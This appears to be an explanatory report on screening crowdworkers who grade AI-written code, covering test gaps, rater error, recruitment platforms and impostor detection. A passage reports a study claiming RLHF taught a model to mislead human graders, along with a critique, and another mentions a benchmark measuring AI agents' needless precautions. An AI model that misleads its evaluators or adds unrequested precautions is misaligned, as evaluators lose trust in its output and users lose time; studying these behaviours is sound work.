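# Screening Crowdworkers for Programming Skill When They Grade Code Written by AI

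## Who grades AI-written code, and what screening is meant to prevent

Companies that build AI coding systems, and researchers who study them, recruit people called *raters* to judge the code those systems write. Some raters are employees or well-known open-source programmers. Many are freelancers who work through a data company, or *crowdworkers*, who sign up on an online platform such as Prolific to do short paid tasks and studies. The employer often never meets them. Before the main work begins, the employer decides which candidates may take part, a step called *screening*.

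Grading AI-written code can pay well. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes Project Marlin, which the data company Snorkel ran for Anthropic, the maker of the coding tool Claude Code. Freelancers with software engineering backgrounds wrote requests, compared the code that two AI models produced and chose the version they preferred. Two of them said they earned $280 per task, with each task taking about an hour. Pay that high gives people who cannot program a reason to lie about their skills.

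### What automatic tests leave out

Computers can check much of the code that AI systems write, which is unusual for AI output. An automatic test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests are cheap and fast, but they cover only what someone thought to test.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives the clearest number on the gap between passing tests and being accepted into a project. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects. Most of the changes had already passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from such projects. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions.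 That noise was large, since they approved only 68% of the human-written changes METR slipped in, all of which the projects had accepted. Some of the AI-written changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the problem. The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, with no feedback, so the share rejected may well be lower for newer systems.

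Security is another gap. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the AI-written code that worked correctly. A third gap is whether the code follows the user's other instructions. In a comparison of 31 models, *SWE-IF* (2025) found that a score combining correctness with following those instructions tracked human preference best.

Tests can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, are broken. Some of its tests check for details that the request never mentioned, so they fail valid answers. Others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. OpenAI used AI agents to look for these faults and also had five experienced engineers review each suspect task. The engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's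 tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

Human approval does not guarantee that AI-written code is good. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 AI-written speed improvements that maintainers had accepted. Nine brought no significant gain or made things worse, and nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. Reviewers catch such problems only if they look for them and know how to find them.

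An employer could use another AI system as the judge instead. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI judges on pairs of answers from which a developer had already chosen one. The best judge matched the developer's choice 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance, depending on the kind of coding work. Those results exclude every case in which swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict. On a small sample, the majority view of human annotators matched the developer 67% to 83% of the time. The AI judges' results probably understate what such judges can do now, because newer models have overtaken those tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. But an employer still needs some programmers to check whether an AI judge agrees with them.

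### What a rater does

In an invented example, two AI systems answer this request: "Write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Leave the caller's list unchanged."

Answer A:

```python
def median(numbers):
    """Return the median of a list of numbers."""
    # Put the numbers in order
    numbers.sort()
    middle = len(numbers) // 2
    # Odd count: take the middle number
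    if len(numbers) % 2 == 1:
        return numbers[middle]
    # Even count: average the two middle numbers
    return (numbers[middle - 1] + numbers[middle]) / 2
```

Answer B:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s) // 2
    return s[m] if len(s) % 2 else (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

The rater's task is to say which answer is better. Both return the right median for any non-empty list, so a test that checks only the returned number passes both. The correct grade is "B is better", because `numbers.sort()` in Answer A rearranges the caller's list, which the request ruled out, whereas `sorted(xs)` in Answer B makes a new one. Answer A nevertheless looks more careful because it has comments and readable names.

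That task is a *pairwise comparison*, a judgement of which of two answers to the same request is better. The choices offered to raters vary. BigCodeArena, a public voting site that Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe in *BigCodeArena*, offers four: A better, B better, tie, or both bad. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) used a six-point scale from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, with no midpoint, so every rater had to favour one. A rater can also score each answer separately, say 2 out of 5 for A and 4 for B, or mark each as correct or incorrect.

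The most demanding form of grading is to find the faults and describe them. METR's maintainers, for instance, either accepted a change or asked for revisions, and they gave a reason and written comments. The form matters for screening because random guessing gets a two-way comparison right half the time, while hardly anyone would guess a specific fault such as "line 4 reorders the caller's list".

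Even a skilled rater may need to run the code to judge it. Zhuo and colleagues point out that mentally simulating long stretches of code is exhausting and often takes specific expertise, and that people who only read code frequently misjudge whether it is correct. Their site therefore runs the code from both answers and lets the voter try the results.

Employers use the grades in two ways, one of which is to measure AI models. Zhuo and colleagues used 4,731 votes to rank ten models with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for contests between pairs. It gives each AI model a strength and sets the chance that a model of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* at e^a / (e^a + e^b). Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model that is one unit stronger than its opponent has about a 73% chance. A computer finds the strengths that best fit the votes.

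The other use is training. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, into four steps:

1. Raters rank several outputs by some criterion.
2. Where several raters judged the same output, the developers combine their rankings, for example by majority.
3. The developers use the rankings to build a reward model, a program that predicts how highly raters would score any output.
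4. They adjust the AI system so that it produces outputs which the reward model scores higher.

Some newer methods skip the last two steps and train directly on the preferences. Project Marlin is an example of this second use. According to the news site dev.ua, it was meant to tune Claude Code's answers to be more like a professional developer's work. A wrong grade therefore affects either a ranking or a model's behaviour.

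### Four reasons for a bad grade

If a rater looks at the median example and wrongly picks Answer A, the employer sees only the error, which could have at least four causes.

| Reason | What happened | Tool aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| The rater lacks the skill | They did not know that `sort()` changes the list, and went by the comments | Knowledge quiz; sample grading test |
| The rater did not pay attention | They know `sort()` well but skipped the second sentence of the request | Attention check |
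| The rater lied about identity or skill | A friend passed the entry test, or the work history is invented | Checks on identity and work history; a quiz also exposes some false claims of skill |
| The rater passed the work to an AI system | They pasted everything into a chatbot and copied its verdict | Rules on AI use, supervised tests, signs of copying in the work |

A *knowledge quiz* consists of short questions that programmers answer easily and others usually cannot. In a *sample grading test*, candidates grade code that already has a known correct grade, which is closer to the actual job than a quiz. An *attention check* is an item that shows whether a participant read the instructions. It does not measure programming skill, so a careful reader who has never programmed will pass it. Platforms also offer *prescreeners*, which filter members based on what they say about themselves. These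 are an inexpensive way to narrow the pool of candidates, but they don't detect lies.

The reasons overlap in practice. People mostly lie about skill because they lack it, though a competent programmer might also lie about who or where they are to get work otherwise closed to them. Passing the work to an AI system is different because the grade may well be right. A good chatbot would probably spot the `sort()` problem. But the employer has paid for a person's judgement and received a machine's, including any biases it has. For example, the AI judges that Mittal and colleagues tested preferred longer explanations of code in chat, while the human developers preferred shorter ones. Crowdworkers' use of AI is not rare. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers with experience of collecting written answers from crowdworkers, and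 44 said they had seen AI-written ones. Most of the 44 had noticed the writing style, which can't be used as a clue when the answer is a single letter.

Mokhova and colleagues combined several checks. They recruited people on Prolific who had a background in software engineering and a computer science degree. Candidates then compared eight pairs of code snippets and had to say which snippet had more comments, was more modular or was more computationally complex. Only those with a perfect score were admitted. Before collecting written reasons for some of the choices, the researchers searched each rater's record for signs of mechanical clicking, such as regular left-right alternation or a repeated sequence. They also compared sample reasons with what ChatGPT and Gemini wrote. This process covers skill, attention and AI use, but it does much less to stop someone from using a borrowed account,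 and the researchers concede that their checks may not be sufficient.

Employers can also check graders after admission with *gold items*, which have known correct grades and are hidden among the ordinary work. A gold item can catch a bad grade whatever the reason, but it cannot show which of the four reasons applies. Surge AI, a company that supplies such grades, lists both hands-on tests of coding ability and "golden sets" among the duties in its job advertisement *Research engineer coding evaluation training data*.

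### When the rater is the measuring instrument

Most of the evidence on screening programmers comes from surveys and user studies, where the data are participants' own opinions or behaviour. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, plan to interview 20 to 50 professionals about how they judge such code. A participant who says she trusts AI-written code whenever it runs may be judging it poorly, but her answer is still valid data. Screening for this kind of study only has to establish that participants are software professionals and that they answer in earnest.

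A rater who picks Answer A has made a measurement error. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, drew this distinction for text labelling. Descriptive annotation surveys what annotators believe, while prescriptive annotation has them apply one belief set by the guidelines. According to Coyne, gold items make sense as a check where raters stand in for the designers' own judgement. Measures of agreement such as *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance, make sense both there and where raters report a matter of fact. Neither check suits a survey of tastes, where disagreement may be the finding.

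Much code grading mixes factual questions with questions of preference, sometimes within a single task. In the study by Mokhova and colleagues, the entry test asked which snippet had more comments, while the main task asked which snippet the rater would rather use. The main question had no right answer, so the researchers deliberately left out the usual measures of agreement. The entry test showed that a rater could see the difference in comments. It could not show that the rater's preference was a good one, but the study did not require that.

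The two settings also differ in duration. The same researchers' busiest raters took a 15-minute entry test and then did roughly two hours of numerical grading, assuming the pace of about 90 pairs an hour measured in a pilot. A commercial project can keep a rater for weeks, which justifies a longer test but also makes cheating more profitable and gives a cheat time to learn what the checks look like.

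On long projects, changes in who is rating can also distort trends in the scores, even when every rater is honest. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied human scores of 2,611 interviews conducted by an AI interviewer. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found that the AI system had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026, less than the gap between those two reviewers. A change in who was reviewing had flattened the trend in the raw scores. Although the study covered interviews rather than code, an employer who compares code grades from month to month runs the same risk, which an entry test cannot remove.

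### The two errors of a screening test

A screening test can admit a candidate who lacks the required skill (a *false admission*) or reject one who has it (a *false rejection*). Making the test stricter usually reduces false admissions but increases false rejections.

How many skilled and unskilled people a test admits depends on who applies. The *base rate* is the share of candidates who have the required skill before anyone tests them. If nearly every applicant can program, even a poor test admits mostly programmers. But if few can, many of the people admitted by a fairly good test may still be unable to program, because so many unskilled people took it. A pass mark that worked on one platform can therefore admit too many unskilled people on another.

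Wrongly admitting a rater is also easier for an employer to discover than wrongly rejecting a good programmer. Somebody can check the admitted rater's grades, but the rejected programmer never produces any, so an employer that looks only at the people it admitted will not find out how many good programmers it rejected.

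## Matching the raters' skill to the judgement asked of them

An employer cannot count false admissions or false rejections until it has defined the required skill. It can do this by taking a few dozen pairs like those the raters will see, working out the correct grade for each, and writing down what a person has to know or do to reach that grade. This works better than a criterion like "knows Python", which fits many people who would miss the fault in the median example as well as those who would catch it.

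### Working out the skill from the task

To grade the median request, a rater needs only to read both of its sentences and know that `numbers.sort()` rearranges the caller's list. Someone who has spent ten years on other languages may not know this about Python. Raters of JavaScript need to know different facts, such as that its `sort()` compares numbers as text by default and so puts 10 before 9. An employer that collects grades for code in six languages needs to know which of the six each rater can judge.

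A rater's knowledge of the subject can matter as much as their knowledge of the programming language. A function that calculates tax may be good Python and still apply the wrong rule. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty point out in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) that scientists often write code to explore data or simulate things they cannot observe, so they do not know beforehand what the correct result looks like. A software engineer from outside the field would know even less about what result to expect.

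Sometimes raters need to know about one particular project. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 pairs of tasks to test whether AI coding agents take needless precautions, such as making extra backups or repeating checks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single fact that determines whether the precaution makes sense, such as whether the program can regenerate the data it is about to delete. In 89 of the pairs, the request is the same in both tasks and the fact is in the project's files. Even a skilled programmer who never opened those files would grade the precaution the same way in both tasks.

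The skill raters need also depends on how much time they have. An employer that allows three minutes per pair needs people who can read unfamiliar code quickly, but if it allows half an hour, a slower, more methodical programmer might do just as well.

The skill raters need also depends on whether they can run the code. If they can't, they have to trace the program in their heads, but with a Python prompt they mainly have to think of a test that reveals the fault. In the median example, a rater who tries both answers on the list 3, 1, 2 gets 2 from each. The fault shows only if the rater also prints the list after the call and sees that Answer A has changed it to 1, 2, 3. When the answers are web pages, many faults are visible on the screen, and someone who cannot program at all might grade the pages quite well.

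The requirement for the median task could be that a rater, given a short Python function, a Python prompt and five minutes, can tell whether the function does anything the request ruled out. That is narrower than "Python developer, five years' experience", and an employer can turn it directly into a test of grading.

### What wrong grades cost

Screening has to be stricter when bad grades do more harm, and the harm depends heavily on the kind of error raters make.

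Suppose model X is better than model Y, and competent raters would prefer X's answer in a share *w* of comparisons. Suppose also that a share *e* of all grades comes from people who pick at random. Those people choose X half the time, so the employer will see X win in this share of comparisons:

(1 − e)w + e/2

If the true figure is 60% and 30% of the grades are random, the measured figure is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.57. X still wins, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 7.

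The employer can make up for this by buying more grades. The usual 95% margin of error on a share *w* measured from *n* grades is 1.96 × √(w(1 − w)/n). It takes about 92 grades to shrink that margin to the size of X's lead when the lead is 10 points, and about 192 when it is 7. As a rule of thumb, the number of grades needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − e)², because random grades multiply the lead by 1 − e while the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of *n*. The factor is about two with 30% random grades and four with 50%.

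Now suppose that the 30% instead judge by a surface feature, preferring code with more comments. Y writes more comments, so these raters pick X only 20% of the time. X then wins 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.48 of the comparisons, and Y comes out ahead. Buying more grades would only make the employer more certain of the wrong answer.

If *q* is the share of comparisons in which the unskilled raters pick the better model, the observed figure is (1 − e)w + eq. When *q* is below one half, X drops below half once *e* passes (w − ½)/(w − q), which is 25% in the example. If the two models are closer, so that competent raters prefer X only 52% of the time, just over 6% of such raters are enough to reverse the ranking. Random raters alone cannot reverse the ranking, however many there are, but they can make the difference too small to distinguish from noise.

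Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *UniCode* for a benchmark with some faulty tasks, and they show how to undo the distortion. For grades, the true figure is the observed figure minus *eq*, divided by 1 − *e*. Here that gives (0.48 − 0.06)/0.7, which is 0.60 again. But the employer has to know *q* as well as *e*. An employer who wrongly assumed the bad grades were random would calculate (0.48 − 0.15)/0.7, or 0.47, and would still name the wrong winner.

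For faulty benchmark tasks, Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating *q* by measuring how often trivial programs pass. An employer of raters could similarly ask a few people who cannot program to grade pairs of answers where it already knows which is better. If they choose the better answer about half the time, each false admission mostly costs money. If they choose it only 20% of the time, even a few false admissions are dangerous, and the employer should accept more false rejections to avoid them.

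### Volunteers who could run the code

BigCodeArena, the public voting site described earlier, offers some evidence on how people grade when nobody has tested them first. Zhuo and colleagues randomly selected 470 of its 4,731 votes and had two experts judge the same conversations without seeing the original votes. Both experts had more than five years' experience with the languages and frameworks involved. They had to run all the code and try out the results, and they had ten minutes for each comparison.

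| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One expert and the original votes | 80.4% | 0.61 |
| The other expert and the original votes | 86.0% | 0.72 |
| The two experts | 83.2% | 0.67 |

Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus that chance agreement. If two people would agree half the time by chance, 80.4% agreement gives (0.804 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.61.

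The experts agreed with the voters about as often as they agreed with each other, which suggests that few votes were careless. If a serious vote matches an expert's 83.2% of the time and a random vote does so 50% of the time, the lower agreement figure of 80.4% implies that about 8% of votes were random. With sampling error, that share could be nearly 20%, but the higher figure of 86.0% suggests that none were random. Zhuo and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to cases where both programs worked but handled inputs or error messages differently, so people's preferences depended on what they happened to try.

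So people can give useful grades without passing an entry test when they can run the code, but there are several reasons not to expect the same from paid raters.

The voters wrote their own requests, so they knew what they wanted and could tell whether they had got it. A paid rater usually has to work out what someone else wanted from the wording of the request. The voters also weren't paid. Their reward was free access to the models, which they got whether or not they claimed to be programmers, so the site gave them no reason to lie about their skill or to click through hundreds of comparisons.

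The voters also included 15 volunteers with programming experience, so they were not entirely a random sample of the public. The researchers recruited these volunteers, gave them detailed guidelines and told them to have at least two exchanges with the models in each conversation. They then discarded all conversations that had fewer than two turns or in which no code had run. These filters removed the votes cast with the least effort and probably kept a larger share of the volunteers' votes than of other people's. If the volunteers cast many of the remaining votes, part of the agreement is between two groups of experienced programmers.

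The kind of work also helped. Web design and games made up 52% of the requests, and in those the better answer is often visible on the screen. Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which people tried out a running program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less. That may be enough time to see that a menu doesn't open, but it is rarely enough to find out that a function fails on an empty file.

Finally, voters can agree with experts and still be wrong. The two groups would agree perfectly if they all liked the same attractive page with a hidden fault.

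### Programmers who accept wrong code

When the correct grade is a matter of fact, researchers can measure raters' errors directly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all with Python experience, whether AI-written programs solved difficult programming problems. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it and write their own tests. They also had a financial incentive to judge carefully, since a correct and fully confident verdict earned $9 and a confident wrong one $1.

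The students misjudged 31.3% of the programs from one version of an AI model and 45.7% of those from a version with further training. On problems that both versions had failed, they accepted 29.6% of the earlier version's programs and 47.9% of the later one's.

How the students tested the programs helps explain this. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs, while the benchmark has about 34 tests per problem. Some of the later version's wrong programs passed every test the students thought of. Their verdicts also correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with whether the program was correct (0.49), so an employer who checked only whether the students agreed with one another would have overestimated their accuracy.

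The paper's explanation for the rise in errors, that training on human approval had taught the model to mislead people, has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs in the training setup. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, the result did not support the original claims. They do not dispute the general worry that training on human approval rewards misleading people. Because their criticism is about how the model was trained, the students' error rates still stand as measurements of ten people judging those particular programs. But an employer shouldn't read the increase as the normal effect of training.

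A larger experiment has since found a similar weakness. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 people who could read Python, two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and had to decide whether the assertion was correct. An assertion here is a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result.

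The participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They were equally confident in both cases, at about 4 out of 5. One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion for this function was wrong only when an element occurred twice in the first list. Of the participants who saw it, 10% judged it correctly, compared with 92% of those who saw the correct assertion.

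People who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 for those who missed it. Participants were less accurate when the comment beside an assertion left out one of its conditions than when the comment described the assertion exactly. Yet these incomplete comments made them more confident than having no comment. So the surface features that can reverse a ranking can also affect programmers.

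Ten more programmers then judged five assertions each while thinking aloud. They gave 11 wrong answers out of 50, and 7 of those relied at least partly on a hunch. When they decided an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through a concrete example on which it failed, mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had.

Grading code requires, in part, the habit of trying to break code that looks right, and general programming ability doesn't guarantee that habit. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code (2025)*, a study of business users, cites earlier research in which both novices and experts had trouble detecting errors in AI-written code. An employer should also look at raters' errors on correct and incorrect code separately, because a rater who approves everything will score 80% if 80% of the programs are correct.

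### Why years of experience are a weak guide

Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that years of experience, which employers often ask for because they are easy to compare, predicted accuracy in their experiment. They found none for Python expertise or practice in writing assertions either. Experience may still matter, because everyone in the study could already read Python and most had programmed for between one and ten years, so the comparison left out complete beginners. With 86 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

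In *Measuring Programming Experience*, Feigenspan and colleagues (2012) gave 128 students a questionnaire about their experience and compared the answers with how well they understood programs. The students' own estimates of their experience were a fairly good guide to their understanding, and a better one than the number of years they had been programming. But these students had nothing to gain by exaggerating, and applicants for well-paid grading work do, so the finding gives little support to screening those applicants by self-reported skill.

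*Construction and Validation of an Instrument for Measuring Programming Skill* (Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå, 2014) measured skill from the performance of 65 professional developers from eight countries, who solved 19 Java programming tasks over two days. Experience correlated with skill among the less experienced developers, but the correlation faded after about four years. One plausible reason is that people learn quickly while everything is new and then mostly repeat what their job requires. How much they learn after that may depend on how varied their work is.

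Experience may also change people's confidence more than their habits. O'Brien and colleagues analysed 527 researchers' accounts of how they had checked a piece of AI-written code. Just over half mentioned running it, while 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. The methods varied little with programming experience, but less experienced programmers trusted the AI tool more than themselves, while experienced ones did the reverse. These are self-reports of a single occasion, and most respondents were scientists, so professional developers may well differ.

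Requiring at least a year or two of experience can still keep out beginners. Raising the minimum from five years to ten is harder to defend, because it turns away many capable people and probably does little to improve the grading.

### The criteria recent studies used

Researchers who needed people to judge code, or material used to test code, have chosen them in very different ways.

| Study | What people judged | Who qualified |
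|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Whether AI-written contest problems were valid | Contest rating of at least 2100 and over five years' experience |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Which of two answers was better, after running both | Over five years' experience with the languages and frameworks |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Whether an assertion was correct | Ability to read Python, and three correct attention checks |
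| Mokhova and colleagues | Which snippet they would rather use | Software background, computer science degree and a perfect score on eight comparisons |
| METR | Whether a project should accept a change | Maintainers of that project |

People earn a contest rating by solving problems, which gives it a clear advantage over years in a job. The five experts whom Zheng and colleagues recruited had ratings from Codeforces, a site where programmers compete in timed contests and their ratings rise or fall with their results. These ratings suited the work because the experts were checking contest problems. They would suit METR's task less well. Contest programs are short and nobody has to maintain them, so a high rating is weak evidence that a person can spot a change that ignores a project's conventions.

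Those experts spent 10 to 20 minutes on each of 113 problems and agreed with one another 92.3% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because they judged 98.2% of the problems to be valid, and raters who approved everything would have agreed even more often on validity.

Academic seniority is another criterion. In Peng, Yin and colleagues' *RepoGenesis* (2026), three AI models scored the tests for a coding benchmark, and when two of the scores differed by more than three points on a ten-point scale, a senior PhD researcher in code generation resolved the disagreement. Such a researcher probably knows how benchmark tests go wrong, but academic seniority doesn't show whether they could judge the security of a payment system.

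Some employers have a recruiter confirm a candidate's work history, which is more reliable than taking the candidate's word because it can expose invented careers. But confirming that someone spent eight years as a developer doesn't show whether they would notice that a function reorders the caller's list when it calls `sort()` on it.

METR's criterion fits its task most closely, because its maintainers make the same decision in their ordinary work. Few employers can copy it, since each project has only a handful of such people. The nearest substitute is to test candidates on a small amount of the actual grading. Wen and colleagues gave their raters warm-up examples and used the error rates to check their skill. The entry comparisons that Mokhova and colleagues used were a similar test, but they were much easier than deciding whether a program is correct.

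## Recruiting candidates and checking what they claim

Where an employer recruits largely determines the base rate of qualified candidates. Sources also differ in price, how many people they can supply and how much information they provide about who those people are.

### Where candidates come from

General crowd platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) can supply hundreds of people within days. Freelance markets such as Upwork show each person's work history, but the employer has to hire people one at a time. Recruitment services and data companies find candidates for a fee. A university department can forward an invitation to its students. An employer can approach developers whose work it already knows.

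In the summer of 2021, Tahaei and Vaniea (2022), in *Recruiting Participants With Programming Skills*, compared four crowd platforms with a mailing list for computer science students. Their final sample was 613 people, and all the crowdworkers among them had said they could program. Everyone answered five easy questions, such as what a compiler does, from a quiz that Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) had published in *Do you really code?*

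| Source | People in the final sample | All five answers correct | Cost per person with all five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student mailing list | 74 | 66 (89%) | $3.76 |
| Clickworker | 38 | 24 (63%) | $21.15 |
| Prolific | 325 | 108 (33%) | $12.57 |
| MTurk | 167 | 14 (8%) | $91.85 |
| Appen | 9 | 0 | none found |

Clickworker's pass rate was higher than Prolific's, but it was based on only 38 people, and the researchers paid more than 1,000 members to take a screening survey to find them. Prolific's own filters screened candidates at no extra cost. Tahaei and Vaniea recommend students first and, among the platforms, Prolific. They advise starting with about three times as many Prolific participants as a study needs.

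Students were cheap partly because they received a chance in a gift card raffle, which would not be enough pay for weeks of grading. They are also hard to recruit in large numbers. Only 80 of the 2,728 students on the mailing list completed the survey, and Danilova and colleagues report that only 40 of 1,600 computer science students joined a study that paid €100. A student who knows what a compiler does may still be a poor grader, since students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted many wrong programs.

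*Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies* (Kaur, Amft and colleagues, 2022) compared 706 people from six sources, mostly by asking them about their own experience. Android developers recruited through the Google Play store had the most professional experience, averaging 11 years, compared with 2.1 for students. But the researchers had to email 76,978 developers to get 103 valid responses. They recommend Upwork for practical coding studies, and MTurk with a screening survey for larger ones.

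The advice on MTurk is hard to reconcile with the table above. In Tahaei and Vaniea's study, MTurk members rated their own programming experience highest of the four groups compared, at 7.2 out of 10, but only 8% passed. Kaur and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their MTurk sample, whose members claimed unusually high proficiency in most languages and frequent use of security tools. Only 43% reported ever having written code to check users' input, compared with 66% to 84% in the other samples. The first MTurk run had produced so many invalid and near-identical answers that the researchers repeated it with two programming questions added. Employers hiring graders have little reason to start with MTurk.

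Upwork looks more promising because the researchers could check profiles and accept only people with a job success rate of at least 90%. Recruiting there was slow, and some freelancers on both Upwork and Freelancer tried to bargain. Only two people applied on Freelancer, so the researchers had to contact candidates individually. That is a nuisance for a ten-minute survey but quite normal when hiring someone for several weeks.

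Paying a recruiter doesn't guarantee skill either. In *Weak Programmers Need Not Apply, LLMs Welcome!*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026) describe an earlier survey by Danilova and two colleagues, who paid a recruitment service €43 for each of 129 respondents. Of these, 96 failed programming tests, and the researchers could use only 22 responses. They then recruited 47 people through their own contacts and the professional network Xing, offering a €20 gift card, and kept 28. An employer that uses a recruiter should ask how the recruiter tested candidates' skill, if at all.

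According to Alami, Zahedi and Ernst (2024), in *Are You a Real Software Engineer?*, Prolific checks a copy of each new member's passport, allows one account per phone number and limits how many accounts share an internet address. These measures make it harder for one person to hold several accounts, but they don't stop someone from falsely claiming to know Python.

### From 680 responses to 55 programmers

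*Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific* (Reid, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) has the most useful figures for planning. The researchers needed people who could program in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. They filtered Prolific's members by self-reported programming skill, then ran a short screening survey that repeated the platform's own questions.

| Step | People removed | People left |
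|---|---|---|
| Submitted the survey | | 680 |
| Contradicted their own prescreener answers | 223 | 457 |
| Failed an attention check or wrote nonsense | 29 | 428 |
| Did not claim to know Node.js | 222 | 206 |
| Missed at least one of seven programming questions | 151 | 55 |

Another 664 people started the survey and never submitted it. The screening cost £193, or about £3.50 for each person who passed.

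The losses have different causes. The 222 people who said they didn't know Node.js were presumably being honest, since the platform's filter covered only programming in general. Some of the 223 who contradicted their profiles may have changed jobs since filling them in, or read the question differently the second time. The last row shows the clearest sign of exaggeration, as nearly three quarters of those who claimed to know Node.js missed a question. Some of them could still have been real programmers who slipped up, because one mistake in seven questions was enough to fail.

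An employer can plan from such figures by working backwards. Suppose it wants 30 raters and expects two thirds of the people it offers work to accept, and half of those who take its sample grading test to pass. It then has to offer work to 45 people and give the grading test to 90. If 55 in 680 survey responses lead to the grading test, it needs about 1,110 responses. In general:

responses needed = raters needed ÷ (pass rate at step 1 × pass rate at step 2 × ...)

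At 35 pence per response, the rate Reid and colleagues offered, the survey would cost about £390 if the employer paid everyone. If the grading test takes 45 minutes and pays £15, it adds £1,350. Together they cost £58 per rater before platform fees. That is much less than the $280 that freelancers on Project Marlin said they earned for a single task, so an employer shouldn't skimp on screening.

The supply of people is a tighter limit. Tahaei and Vaniea filtered Prolific's members by criteria that included full-time work and fluent English, which left 7,797 of 262,334. Collecting 1,110 responses would use up a seventh of such a pool, and the employer could not easily go back to the same people with a corrected survey.

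The pass rates are also uncertain, so it makes sense to run a small pilot first, though it will give only a rough estimate. If 4 of 50 people pass, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%, and an employer with a deadline should budget for a rate near the low end.

### Questions that don't give away the answer

Even if few people lie, liars can make up most of those admitted. Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, warn that impostors can account for a large share of responses when researchers recruit from a rare group. Suppose 2% of a platform's members can program in Rust, and 5% of the others would falsely claim they can to get paid work. Out of 1,000 members, 20 would claim the skill truthfully and 49 falsely. Impostors would then make up 71% of those claiming the skill, even though about 95% of all members answered honestly.

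If *b* is the base rate and *l* is the share of unskilled people who lie, the share of impostors among those who claim the skill is:

(1 − b)l / (b + (1 − b)l)

This assumes that everyone with the skill says so. If half the candidates had the skill, the same 5% who lie would make up less than 5% of the people admitted. So an employer looking for people who know an uncommon language needs to rely much less on candidates' claims than one looking for any programmer.

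In *On Recruiting Experienced GitHub Contributors for Interviews and Surveys on Prolific*, Ebert, Serebrenik and colleagues (2022) asked 300 people whether they had contributed to an open-source project and whether they had reviewed code changes in one. The desired answers were easy to guess. Seventy-four people said yes to both questions. The researchers invited 54 of them and interviewed eight, only two of whom had the experience the study needed.

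Ebert and colleagues say the other six had a different idea of what "open source" means, so they may not have been lying. The researchers had not caught the misunderstanding in three pilots. They then tried more specific questions on 22 new people, none of whom qualified. Sixteen had no account on GitHub, the main site where open-source developers share code. One reported having submitted six proposed code changes there but said in the next answer that they had never submitted any to an open-source project.

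Screening questions work better when candidates can't tell which answer qualifies them for the work. Instead of "Do you program in Rust?", the employer can ask "Which of these have you used in the past month?" and list a dozen languages and tools. Including a made-up tool helps expose people who tick everything. Repeating the platform's prescreener questions, as Reid and colleagues did, takes almost no effort and catches people who have forgotten what they claimed, though not those who repeat the same lie.

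Reid and colleagues also stated their requirements in the study description, which lets honest people who lack the skill stay away without wasting their time. This seems to conflict with hiding the wanted answer, but an employer can do both by describing what it will test and leaving out requirements it can check only by asking. For example, the employer could write "You will compare pairs of Python functions, and there is a grading test" but omit "You must have at least three years' experience," which would show a dishonest candidate what to claim.

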